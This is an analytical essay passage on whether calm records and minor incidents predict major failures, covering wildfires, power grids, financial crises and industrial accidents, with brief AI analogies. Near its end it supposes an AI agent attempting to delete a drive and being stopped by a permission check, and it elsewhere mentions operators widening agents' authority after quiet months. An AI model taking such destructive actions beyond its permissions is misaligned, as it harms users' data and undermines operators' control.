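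### Preventing small failures

For much of the twentieth century, the United States Forest Service tried to put out every wildfire quickly. Small fires burn dead wood and young trees that can otherwise build up and fuel a much larger fire. Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998) showed how this could happen in a simple computer model. The model adds trees to a grid one at a time and occasionally drops a match, which burns any tree it hits and every tree connected to it. When matches fall less often, the trees form larger connected groups between fires, and the biggest fires become bigger.

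In such a forest, a falling number of fires would look like success. Foresters can see the danger by measuring how much fuel there is and how continuously it covers the ground.

Whether suppression has this effect depends on the type of vegetation. The evidence is strong for dry pine forests in the western United States, where scars in tree rings show that light fires used to be frequent, but weak for California's shrublands. Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999) examined records of fires in those shrublands since 1910 and found that fires had not become larger, and that large fires did not depend on old, accumulated vegetation.

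Suppression can also make the average fire worse without any build-up of fuel. Kreider and colleagues (2024) point out that crews succeed mostly against mild fires, so the fires that escape are those burning in extreme weather. The same selection can occur with software. If automatic safeguards stop all minor errors, the remaining failures will be more severe on average, even if the system has not become more dangerous. A rise in average severity is therefore weak evidence of growing fragility unless the number of severe failures also rises.

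Carreras, Dobson and colleagues (2003) simulated a power grid in which demand grew slowly and engineers strengthened the lines that were overloaded during a blackout. Small blackouts therefore led to upgrades that helped prevent larger ones. When the researchers let operators prevent failures that involved only a few overloaded lines, small blackouts became rarer but large ones became more common, because the grid was operating closer to its limits.

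The researchers claim only that preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely in some cases. Real grid planners also strengthen lines based on forecasts and engineering studies, without waiting for a blackout. If they do that well enough, preventing small blackouts need not have this effect.

Grid operators can look for growing fragility by measuring how outages spread. If each line failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to a total of two on average, because 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the average rises to 0.9, the total rises to ten. The number of initial failures might be the same in both cases, so an operator who counted only those would not notice the change.

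The closest AI case is the workaround that hid a deeper fault in Anthropic's Claude. But nothing suggests that the fault grew worse while hidden, so the case shows a loss of information without the buildup seen in forests. An operator can limit that loss by counting every time a workaround, retry or fallback takes effect, even when the user receives a correct answer.

### Dependence on something that rarely fails

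A service can become more dangerous to its users without changing if more of them stop preparing for its failure. Google found this with Chubby, an internal service that helps programs on different machines coordinate their work. Mike Burrows wrote in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006) that developers tended to treat Chubby as though it were always available. One team built a system of hundreds of machines that began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new main server. As a result, the effects of a single failure lasted about 100 times as long and reached about 100 times as many machines.

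Local installations of Chubby failed fairly often. In a sample totaling 700 days of operation, Google recorded 61 outages, but 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds, which most applications could tolerate. The global installation, which had copies in widely separated places, almost never went down. Developers added more and more services that could not work without it, so its rare outages became visible to Google's customers.

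Google responded by causing outages on purpose. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider has promised. If the global installation had not used up its permitted downtime in a quarter, engineers shut it down. A 99.95% availability target, for example, permits about 65 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. The planned outages revealed unsafe dependencies soon after developers had added them, when they were easier to fix.

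Chubby's availability could not have revealed this problem, because high availability encouraged the dependence. The relevant measure is how much stops working when the service is down. A company can estimate this from a list of dependencies, but a controlled outage also reveals dependencies that nobody wrote down.

Google's account of the mechanism is persuasive, but it includes no figures on how many dependencies the planned outages removed or how much harm they prevented. Some of the growth in dependence may also have come from Google's own growth. Depending on a reliable service is often sensible, and a deliberate outage is sure to disrupt users in order to prevent harm that might never occur. Such an outage would be hard to justify for a service on which people's lives depend, unless a tested backup was available.

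Early evidence from medicine suggests that doctors can come to depend on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the tool, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. A hospital that tracked results only with the tool switched on would have missed this decline. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the difference. People may also watch a reliable system less closely, and either effect would make its eventual failure more harmful.

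### Strength against expected disturbances

Engineers usually protect a system against the disturbances they know about. Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control theorist, argued in 1999 that this can produce a system that copes very well with the disturbances its designers expected and very badly with rare or unforeseen ones. They called this *highly optimised tolerance*. In one of their examples, a forest owner knows where sparks usually land and cuts most of the firebreaks there. The average loss is low, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a huge unbroken area.

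A simplified version of their mathematics shows the trade-off. Suppose one kind of disturbance occurs 100 times a year and another occurs once. The designer divides 11 units of protection between them, and each event causes a loss equal to one divided by the units assigned to its kind. Total losses are lowest when protection is proportional to the square root of frequency, so the common disturbance gets ten units and the rare one gets one.

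| Annual loss | Protection divided 10 to 1 | Protection divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| The rare disturbance stays rare | 11 | 18 |
| The rare disturbance becomes as common as the other | 110 | 36 |

As long as conditions match the designer's expectations, the tuned system's losses are about 40% lower than those of the evenly protected system. If the rare disturbance becomes common, they are three times as high. The tuned system would look better in ordinary performance data until that change occurred. To see the weakness earlier, the designer would have to test the system with disturbances that weren't used in its design, or recalculate the losses assuming different disturbance frequencies.

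The fragility in Carlson and Doyle's model comes partly from the decision to minimise the average loss. When Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) changed the designer's goal to give very large losses more weight than they have in an average, the chance of a disaster fell dramatically, so good design need not create this weakness. Carlson and Doyle's theory is of little use for understanding systems that nobody has optimised closely, or for estimating how likely an unforeseen disturbance is.

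Image-recognition experiments provide direct evidence of this trade-off in AI, although not in deployed systems. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues trained models on pictures with added random noise, or with small changes chosen to cause errors. Both methods made the models better at recognising noisy pictures, but worse with some other distortions, such as fog and altered contrast. A developer who tested only with noise would have seen only the improvement. The older Stanford comparison of image models suggests that pre-training on broad data may ease the trade-off.

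## Does calm in financial markets predict crises?

Case studies of failures lack a comparison group, but financial history provides one. Economists have long records of share prices and banking crises for many countries, so they can compare the years before a crisis with years that no crisis followed. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) did this in *Learning from History* for 60 countries over up to 211 years. They studied calm in the form of low volatility, which means that share prices fluctuate little. A steady metric like this is different from a record without crises, since a country can go decades without a banking crisis while its share prices swing widely.

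### How calm could lead to a crisis

The economist Hyman Minsky argued in the 1970s that "stability is destabilizing". After some years with few defaults, lenders ask for less security and borrowers take on more debt. At first, most borrowers can pay the interest and the principal out of their income. Later, more of them can pay only the interest and have to replace each loan with a new one when it falls due. Eventually some can't even pay the interest, and they depend on the assets they bought rising in price. A small rise in interest rates or a pause in price growth can then force them to sell, which lowers prices and gets other borrowers into trouble.

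Minsky's borrowers and lenders become too optimistic, but Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov showed in 2014 that calm can be dangerous even if nobody misjudges the risk. In their model, banks buy assets with borrowed money and keep some capital of their own to absorb losses. If the shocks that hit the economy become smaller, the same capital can support more borrowing, so banks borrow more. When a run of losses uses up much of their capital, they sell assets, prices fall, and other banks lose capital and have to sell too. Smaller shocks therefore don't make crises correspondingly milder, and can even make them more likely. Brunnermeier and Sannikov called this the *volatility paradox*.

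A bank may also take more risk by following its own rules. Many banks limit their *value at risk*, the loss that a position should exceed on only one day in 100. If daily price changes follow a bell curve, the value at risk is 2.33 times the daily volatility times the size of the position. Suppose a trading desk has $30 million of capital and a value-at-risk limit of $7 million, and must estimate volatility from the past year's prices.

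| | After a turbulent year | After a calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated daily volatility | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Largest position allowed | $200 million | $600 million |
| Reported value at risk | $7 million | $7 million |
| Loss if prices fall by 5% | $10 million | $30 million |

The desk reports the same risk in both years, but after the calm year a 5% fall would wipe out all its capital instead of a third of it. If the calm is genuine and lasting, a 5% fall has also become much less likely, and the larger position may be reasonable. But if volatility returns to 1.5%, the limit forces the desk to sell $400 million of assets, probably into a falling market and at the same time as other firms with similar limits.

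Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Danielsson and colleagues cite Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin, who found that financial firms' *leverage*, the ratio of their assets to their capital, can rise in booms. Adrian and Shin attributed this to risk management that uses volatility as an input.

### Two centuries of share prices

A typical wealthy country has a banking crisis about every 37 years, so a few decades of data from one country would contain hardly any. Danielsson and colleagues therefore collected monthly share prices from 1800 to 2010, though only the United States and Britain have data for the whole period and the average country has 62 years. They took the crisis dates from a list by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which defines a crisis as the closure, merger or public takeover of financial institutions, or large-scale government aid to an important one.

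For each country and year, the researchers measured volatility as the standard deviation of 12 monthly inflation-adjusted returns. The 12 months ran from July to June, leaving a gap of at least six months before the year in which a crisis might start. Without the gap, they might have mistaken the early turbulence of a crisis for a sign that preceded it.

They then had to define "calm", because normal volatility differs between countries and changes over the decades. It averaged more than 50% a year in Turkey and 16% in developed countries. The researchers estimated a slow-moving trend for each country, using only the data available up to each year, and measured how far volatility was above or below it. They averaged these deviations over the previous five years and tested volatility above and below the trend separately. They also accounted for income, inflation, public debt, political institutions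 and recent crises.

Prolonged low volatility predicted banking crises, but the level of volatility did not once the other variables were included. For each percentage point that volatility stayed below its trend over five years, the chance of a crisis starting in the next year was 1.01 percentage points higher. The average chance is about 3% a year, so this is an increase of roughly a third. The regression tables don't show whether volatility is annual or monthly, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it is monthly, one point equals about 3.5 points of annual volatility, and the effect per annual point is less than a third as large.

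The effect was 0.64 percentage points when the researchers averaged over one year, 0.80 over three, 1.01 over five and 0.84 over ten. Over eleven years, they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They suggest that imbalances take several years to build up, and that people eventually get used to calm and stop adding risk because of it. The method may also contribute to the decline, because during a long calm the trend gradually follows volatility down until that volatility no longer counts as low. The margins of error for one year and five years overlap, so the peak at five years is uncertain.

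High volatility had an estimated effect of 0.66 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for low volatility. The high-volatility estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 1.01. The data are therefore stronger evidence that unusual calm precedes crises than that calm is more dangerous than turbulence.

### Where the result holds and where it fails

The finding held in most of the researchers' checks, including when they estimated the trend in other ways, used a list of crises merged from several sources, or excluded the world wars, the Great Depression, the 2008 crisis and other clusters. It was stronger in developed countries than in emerging ones.

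The relationship did not hold between 1800 and 1913. The estimate for that period had the opposite sign, although this means little with only 239 observations. Danielsson and colleagues explain that few people owned shares then and that most banks were partnerships, whose owners had different reasons to take or avoid risk. The years 1967 to 2006 in 24 wealthy countries also provided too little data to detect the relationship, but it reappeared when the researchers extended the same countries' records to the full two centuries.

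One of their checks is weaker than it looks. Crises often strike many countries at once, so the researchers grouped them into 48 episodes and averaged the volatility deviations of the preceding five years. The average was 0.53 points below trend, just enough to be statistically significant. But by a count of their published list, volatility had been below trend before only 27 of the 48 episodes and above trend before the rest. Without four episodes that have large negative values, three in Argentina and one in Peru, the average is almost exactly zero. Very high inflation had probably raised the trend in both countries, which would make ordinary volatility look like unusual calm. This doesn't overturn the main result, which also compares crisis years with uneventful ones and holds for developed countries alone.

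The study also found that a country that had a banking crisis in the past five years was less likely to have another. The estimate implies that one recent crisis cuts the odds of a new one to about a fifth of what they would otherwise be. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people become more cautious after a crisis, which would fit Minsky's argument. But part of the effect may come from the way the list was made, because it includes only the year each crisis began, and a country still in a crisis can hardly start another. The estimate also compares countries only by whether they had a crisis in the last five years, so it does not show that the risk keeps rising through a second or third decade without one.

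The 2016 draft of *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016) reported that both unusually high and unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the 2018 version calls the evidence for high volatility weak. Among other kinds of crisis, the draft found that both high and low volatility made stock-market crises more likely, while no form of volatility affected currency crises. Minsky's mechanism works through borrowing, so it is reasonable that the link appears for banks and not for currencies, but the finding is therefore not a general law about calm, even within finance.

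### How useful is low volatility as a warning?

An indicator can have a real relationship with crises and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Danielsson and colleagues tested low volatility with a standard measure, the probability that an indicator assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen crisis year than to a randomly chosen uneventful one. Low volatility scored 76%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect indicator.

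That figure is compatible with many false alarms. If the indicator's scores in crisis years and in other years follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches two thirds of crises would also raise an alarm in about 28% of other years. Because crises start in only about 3% of years, 14 out of 15 alarms would be false. Some of these would be early warnings of later crises, since the calculation counts only crises that start in the following year.

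The 76% may also overstate how well the model predicts crises. The main model includes allowances for decades and regions in which crises were unusually common, and the paper does not make clear whether this calculation kept them. A forecaster in 2005 could not have known that the decade would have unusually many crises. On a scale where zero means no better than guessing the average rate, the full model scores 0.106 with the allowances and only 0.029 without them.

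A more demanding test used only past data for each forecast. The researchers fitted the model to the years up to 1980, forecast 1981, added that year's data, and repeated this up to 2010. On a similar scale, where any positive value means that the forecasts were informative, low volatility scored 22%, or 18% when the forecasts began in 1960. The researchers knew that markets had been calm before 2008, which could have influenced their choice of indicator. But Minsky had published his hypothesis long before most of the crises in the forecast period, so the researchers did not invent the hypothesis to fit those crises.

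*Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (2018), a shorter account by the same three economists, argues that regulators should prefer low volatility as a warning sign to the more common indicators, which signal danger when volatility is high. Calm encourages banks to lend more and to riskier borrowers. The loans start to fail some years later, and volatility jumps only when the crisis has arrived. By the time high volatility triggers an alarm, regulators probably already know about the crisis. Methods that treat growing fluctuations as a warning of breakdown take the opposite approach.

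But a warning that comes years early is hard to act on. In June 2014, Janet Yellen, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said she was concerned that low volatility might encourage risk-taking. The United States had no banking crisis in the next five years.

### Measuring the build-up directly

If calm is dangerous because it leads to borrowing, regulators could track the borrowing itself. Danielsson and colleagues tested the link with credit data for 37 countries since the 1960s and leverage data for 31 countries since the 1980s. Both credit and leverage tended to rise above their trends after several years of low volatility. Leverage did so even after the researchers accounted for the amount of credit, but the leverage result rests on only 118 observations.

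Credit growth doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of low volatility. If it did, the effect should shrink when the model also includes credit. But when Danielsson and colleagues added a measure of how far credit was above trend, the estimated effect was larger than in their main analysis, though the sample was smaller and more recent. Calm may also contribute to crises through riskier loans or leverage, which total credit does not capture.

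Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, found that credit growth was a powerful predictor of financial crises in 14 countries between 1870 and 2008. Their credit model scored 72% on the measure of discrimination described above. When Danielsson and colleagues used the same sample and list of crises, low volatility alone scored 80%, and the two indicators together scored 85%. The models differ, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that each indicator adds some information the other lacks.

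Credit growth alone is a weak predictor of financial crises. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, examined 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When private debt relative to the size of the economy had grown one standard deviation faster than usual over three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about five percentage points higher. Debt growth explained only 2.5% of the variation in whether a crisis followed.

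Forecasts improved considerably when the researchers combined credit growth with asset price growth. They defined a "red zone" as a year in which three-year credit growth was in the top fifth of the sample and three-year price growth was in the top third, using share prices for businesses and house prices for households. When neither credit nor prices were growing fast, a country had about a 7% chance of a crisis within three years. The chance was 45% in the business red zone and 37% in the household red zone. A looser "yellow zone" required credit growth only in the top two fifths and price growth in the top two thirds.

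| Signal | Crises it preceded | Signals with no crisis within three years | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zone for businesses | 40% | 55% | 2.9 years |
| Red zone for households | 48% | 63% | 3.7 years |
| Red zone for either | 64% | 64% | 3.6 years |
| Red zone for both | 16% | 21% | 3.0 years |
| Yellow zone for either | 82% | 80% | 6.3 years |

A regulator who wants to catch more crises has to accept more false alarms. A signal that requires overheating in both sectors is usually followed by a crisis, but it misses five crises in six. The yellow zone precedes most crises but is active in about 40% of all country-years. Extending the period after a business red-zone signal from three years to four raised the share followed by a crisis only from 45% to 48%, so most of the false alarms were not simply a year early.

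These figures come from about 50 crises, and many of the signals cluster around the same few booms, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also set the thresholds using the full sample, including years a forecaster would not yet have seen. They report similar results when they base the thresholds only on past data, and when they end the analysis before the 2008 crisis.

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, before its crisis began in 2007. Germany was not near either zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each zone. Using a model that included those global shares, Greenwood and colleagues estimated Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%, and one began in 2008. A regulator who watched only German borrowers would have missed a danger that German banks shared with the rest of the world.

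Greenwood and colleagues argue that signals this strong justify early action, such as requiring banks to hold more capital, unless false alarms are implausibly expensive. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel are more cautious, because some credit booms are a sensible response to a stronger economy and suppressing all of them could reduce growth and employment. The signals are also hard to judge afterwards, because a regulator who acts on a correct warning and prevents a crisis will appear to have responded to a false alarm.

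Credit and asset prices are better warnings than calm because they measure how much damage a shock could do, whereas volatility measures how many shocks have recently reached share prices. For much the same reason, the ratio of load to threshold is a better warning for a computing service than its error rate. The red zone does not require calm, since share prices can swing widely during a steep rise and lenders can still become overconfident.

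### Would AI make markets calmer and crises worse?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, predicted that AI would "lower volatility and fatten the tails", which means smaller daily price movements but more frequent extreme events. If they are right, the spread of AI in finance would improve the metric that people use to judge whether markets are safe.

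The argument begins with the choice a financial firm faces after a shock. The firm can stay, by holding its assets or buying more at the lower price, or it can run, by selling and calling in loans. Staying is profitable if the shock passes but can bankrupt the firm if a crisis follows. The more firms run, the more dangerous it becomes to stay, because the first to sell gets the best price.

AI systems would assess a shock and act on it faster than people can. If they judge it minor, they buy, prices recover and a disturbance that might once have caused stress disappears. If they conclude that a firm's survival is at stake, each tries to sell before the others, and a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Firms that buy their AI systems and data from the same few suppliers would tend to see the same danger at the same moment. A central banker might have no time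 to persuade them to hold on, as J. P. Morgan persuaded other New York bankers in 1907.

Danielsson and Uthemann support this with reasoning and analogies. They cite older trading algorithms, which they hold responsible for the stock-market crash of 19 October 1987 and several later "flash crashes". They acknowledge that AI had not yet caused any notable crisis. Trading algorithms show that automated selling can trigger more selling, but the 1987 crash is not evidence about whether AI makes ordinary days calmer.

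Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction of calmer days and more extreme events is expert judgment. They present no data of their own on volatility or crises, and no formal model that supports the prediction. Testing it will be slow, because a typical wealthy country has a systemic crisis in only about one year in 43. Daily volatility could fall noticeably within a few years, but a change in the frequency of crises might take decades to establish.

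One part of their argument is closer to Minsky's. AI learns well from ordinary days, which provide plenty of data, but poorly from crises, which are rare and differ in their details. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect users to depend on AI more and more without understanding its limits. If users do this because AI performs well on ordinary days, they are relying on results that provide little evidence of how it will perform in a crisis. This argument is not specific to banks. But it is a hypothesis about how people will respond to good performance, and the volatility study did not test it because its data end in 2010.

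### What would have to be true of another system

Low volatility endangers a bank only when lenders, traders or a formula respond to it by taking more risk. The finding therefore carries over only to systems in which a person or an algorithm changes its behaviour in response to calm. An operator that raises an AI agent's spending limit after every month without an incident has created a rule much like the trading desk's. If the operator keeps the agent's permissions, workload and supervision fixed regardless of its record, this mechanism is absent, and the ordinary statistics of rare events apply to the record.

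The response also has to go further than the improvement in safety justifies. If a repaired agent makes serious errors a tenth as often, its operator may be able to double its workload and still expect fewer of them. The danger is greatest when the calm reflects easy conditions, because the operator then adds risk although the system is no safer. The added risk also has to be missing from the metric, as it was from the desk's reported value at risk. A higher spending limit doesn't affect an agent's incident count until something goes wrong, and then each mistake can cost more.

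For the outcome to resemble a financial crisis, the parts of the system would also have to be connected. Banks can bring about one another's losses because they hold similar assets and sell them at the same time. Agents that share a model, a credential or a server could also fail together, whereas agents with excessive permissions but separate tasks might cause unrelated losses. An operator can check whether it responds to quiet periods by expanding agents' authority if it compares the date of each expansion with the incident record available at the time. If it consistently expanded an agent's authority after quiet months, without new evidence about the agent's safety, it is behaving as Minsky expected lenders to.

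## Do minor accidents and near misses predict major ones in industry?

Managers of factories and building sites have often watched small accidents for warning of large ones, on the theory that the ratio between the two is stable. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, set out this theory in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

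If the proportions in *Heinrich's triangle* were fixed, the rarity of serious accidents would largely stop being a problem for estimating their risk. A factory that has one death in 20 years may record hundreds of mishaps in a single year, and its managers could use those to estimate the risk of a death. They could also reduce that risk by preventing any kind of mishap.

Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his numbers. His "major" injuries also included any case reported to an insurer, most of which were far from fatal. In 1969, Frank Bird examined about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies and found different proportions: one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible harm. Any large collection of accidents has an average ratio, but that average doesn't show that the ratio is the same for every hazard, or that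 reducing the number of small accidents also reduces the number of large ones. In later editions of his book, Heinrich specified that the 330 accidents were of the same kind, a condition that many users of the triangle have ignored.

### Injury rates and deaths in construction

American companies usually track the *total recordable incident rate* (TRIR), which counts injuries that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested what this rate predicts, using monthly figures from ten construction companies. They fitted a statistical model to each company's past rates and checked its predictions against data they had held back. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so they call the rate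 96–98% random. They also found no association between the rate and deaths.

"Random" here means that a company's injury count varies by chance around its average. If a company averages two injuries a month, someone who knows that average exactly will still guess next month's count correctly only about 27% of the time. A low prediction score therefore doesn't mean that all companies are equally dangerous. Hallowell and colleagues found that past rates predicted future ones reasonably well once they had at least 100 months of data.

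Their calculation of how many hours of work a meaningful injury rate requires is more useful. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. Narrowing that interval to between 0.95 and 1.05 would take about 1,540 injuries, because the relative margin of error on a count is roughly 1.96 divided by its square root. At one injury per 200,000 hours, that means about 307 million hours, or a year's work by more than 150,000 people. Few companies are that large, yet many report the rate to two decimal places and use it to choose contractors or set bonuses.

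The study's figure for total hours worked is almost certainly wrong. Hallowell and colleagues report 3.26 trillion hours, over 17 years in their summary and 15 in their description of the data. The peer-reviewed version by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), published under the same title, also gives 15 years. To reach that total in 15 years, the ten companies would have needed an average of about 11 million full-time workers each, more than the entire US construction industry employs. By comparison, CII, a construction research group, collected 1.9 billion hours from 61 organisations for 2024. If the true total was 3.26 billion, the average company had about 11,000 workers, which is plausible.

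The finding about deaths depends on this total, but the calculation of confidence intervals doesn't. At the usual death rate in American construction, 3.26 billion hours would include roughly 160 deaths, spread over 1,800 monthly company records. With so few deaths, a modest association could easily go undetected. The article gives neither the number of deaths nor a margin of error for the association. The full analysis is in a doctoral dissertation by Rico Salas, one of the co-authors. The study is therefore good evidence that monthly injury rates are too noisy to guide decisions, but weaker evidence that injuries and deaths are unrelated.

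### Airlines, Finnish construction and the problem of reporting

Aviation provides a similar negative result. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang used data from January 1990 to March 1996 to compare major American airlines' rates of non-fatal events with a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight.

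| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks, and this negative correlation was stronger for more serious events. But the United States had only about ten major airlines, and with ten data points, a correlation weaker than about 0.63 in either direction can't be distinguished statistically from zero.

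The differences in death risk between airlines may have been due to chance. Between 1987 and 1996, the risk at USAir was about five times that of its main rivals. Barnett and Wang calculate that if all of these airlines were equally safe, there would still be about an 11% chance of one having at least as large a share of the losses as USAir did. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of its rivals'. No indicator could have predicted differences that were mostly luck, so the negative correlations don't show that non-fatal events are uninformative, let alone that they are a good sign.

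Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found a much stronger negative correlation (−0.82) between non-fatal and fatal accident rates in Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991. Other changes over those 15 years, such as in the type of building work or the rules for reporting injuries, could have moved the two rates in opposite directions, so the correlation can't establish the conclusion some later writers drew, that reducing minor injuries towards zero makes deaths more likely.

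Underreporting probably explains at least some of these results, because a supervisor can hide a sprained wrist much more easily than a death. If dangerous employers also discourage reports, they will have few recorded injuries and many deaths. A study by Mendeloff and Burns (2013) found this pattern across American states, where high death rates tended to go with low rates of non-fatal injury.

Companies give their staff reasons to under-report injuries. The Construction Safety Research Alliance, which also published Hallowell's study, surveyed 72 companies for its *Annual Safety in Practice Report* (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025). A third of them tied pay to safety figures, and nearly all of those used the recordable rate. Some respondents said this discouraged reporting. In a separate comparison of 29 companies, those that had begun to give the recordable rate less emphasis saw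 it rise about 30% relative to the others. Oguz Erkal and colleagues think the rise probably reflects fuller reporting.

That is plausible, but the researchers interpret another result in the opposite way. When companies adopted a chart that helps workers recognise hazards, the recordable rate fell by about 43%, which they took as a real reduction in injuries. The alliance promotes both changes. Without a separate measure of how many injuries go unreported, such as clinic records, nobody can tell whether a rising rate is due to more honest reporting or more dangerous work.

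### Mines where near misses predicted deaths

The best evidence for the triangle comes from American mines, where the law requires operators to report many kinds of accidents. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading*, followed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, during which 469 people died. They examined whether a mine that reported more injuries or near misses in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident the next, after accounting for hours worked. Yorio and Moore had earlier studied an overlapping sample of mines from 2000 to 2012.

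| Events in the previous year | Change in the odds of a fatal accident per extra event, 2006–2017 | Earlier study, 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | No detectable link | Link found |
| Injuries with days lost or restricted duty | +2% | No detectable link |
| Other reportable injuries | +4% | No detectable link |
| Near misses | +3% | Link found |

Only the result for near misses appeared in both studies. These near misses were events that could have killed someone, and mines have to report them. They include unplanned explosions, roof falls that force miners to withdraw, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes.

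If a mine has a 1% chance of a fatal accident next year, ten extra near misses raise it to only about 1.3%. An inspector who predicted a fatal accident that year at every mine with such an increase would nearly always be wrong, but near-miss counts could still help an agency with thousands of mines decide which to inspect first.

The models included only hours worked and the number of events, and did not separate coal mines from the sand and gravel pits that made up almost half of the sample. A coal mine with an unstable roof tends to have more near misses and more deaths than a gravel pit. The study therefore shows that near misses help identify the more dangerous mines, but not that an increase in near misses at one mine predicts an accident there.

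A mine that had a fatal accident was also likely to report about 67% more near misses the next year. Yorio and colleagues suggest that a death makes miners and managers more alert and more willing to report. If so, an increase in reported near misses can reflect greater care as well as greater danger, even where reporting is compulsory.

### Why a shared cause matters

These results are compatible if minor events predict major ones only when they share a cause. Yorio and colleagues cite a study by Linda Bellamy (2015) of 23,000 serious reportable incidents. She concluded that frequent, less severe accidents reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. For example, a roof fall that hurts nobody, unlike a cut finger, is good evidence about the risk of a fatal roof fall.

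Physical energy explains part of the difference. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) cites research in which hazards with less than 500 joules of energy most often led to first aid, while those with more than 1,500 joules most often led to a serious injury or death. An adult who falls two metres hits the ground with about 1,500 joules. Many minor injuries come from hazards that are unlikely to kill anyone, however often those injuries occur.

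A site's total number of minor injuries can drop while its risk of a death rises. Suppose that hand tools never kill anyone, but falls cause one death for every 50 minor injuries. If the site introduces better gloves but stops checking its scaffolding to save time, hand injuries could decrease by more than injuries from falls increase.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries from hand tools in a year | 100 | 50 |
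| Minor injuries from falls in a year | 5 | 10 |
| All minor injuries | 105 | 60 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The site has 43% fewer minor injuries but twice the risk of a death. Counting falls separately would reveal the problem, although with numbers this small it might take several years to tell the increase from chance.

Different hazards can also share a cause, such as understaffing or managers who ignore safety. Kongsvik and colleagues surveyed 2,188 workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations and found that their views of their employer's commitment to safety predicted incidents over the next 12 months. Where bad management affects every hazard, a high total of minor accidents and near misses may be a sign of major accidents to come. A low total is less reassuring, because managers may have concentrated on the hazards that affect the total and neglected the others.

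The number of folders an AI agent misnames is probably a poor guide to the risk that it will delete a drive, unless both errors result from the same misreading of instructions. The number of attempted deletions blocked by a permission check would be a much better guide.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid flowed into an old relief system that vented to the open air. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

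In 2004, the refinery reported the lowest injury rate in its history. The US Chemical Safety Board found in 2007 that BP's executives had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that the refinery's equipment and chemicals were under control. But the number of incidents in which dangerous substances escaped from pipes or vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers also died in accidents at the site in 2004.

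Some of the warnings concerned the same equipment. Between 1994 and 2004, the relief system was involved in eight serious incidents, six of which produced vapour clouds at or near ground level. Operators had also filled the tower above the range of its level gauge in most of its start-ups over the previous five years. None of this affected the injury rate because nobody had been hurt. Yorio and colleagues quote the board's conclusion that injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event".

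The *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig that Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. On 20 April 2010, executives from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on this record. That night oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the crew had misread a pressure test and then missed signs that the well was flowing.

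Two earlier events gave evidence of how well the crew could control a well, which the rig's injury record did not measure. On 8 March, oil or gas entered the same well, and the crew took about half an hour to notice. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, relaxed their watch after a successful pressure test and had to shut in a well that was already blowing out. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they did not reach the *Deepwater Horizon*'s crew. In 2011, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, based on company-wide statistics that the disaster had barely affected.

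Many refineries and rigs with low injury rates never explode, so neither case shows that a low rate is a bad sign. The evidence of a worsening trend is stronger for Texas City, where leaks were increasing, than for the *Deepwater Horizon*, where the warnings were two separate events. After Texas City, the oil and chemical industries adopted indicators for such hazards that are separate from injury rates.

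### Do incident reports stop working in very safe systems?

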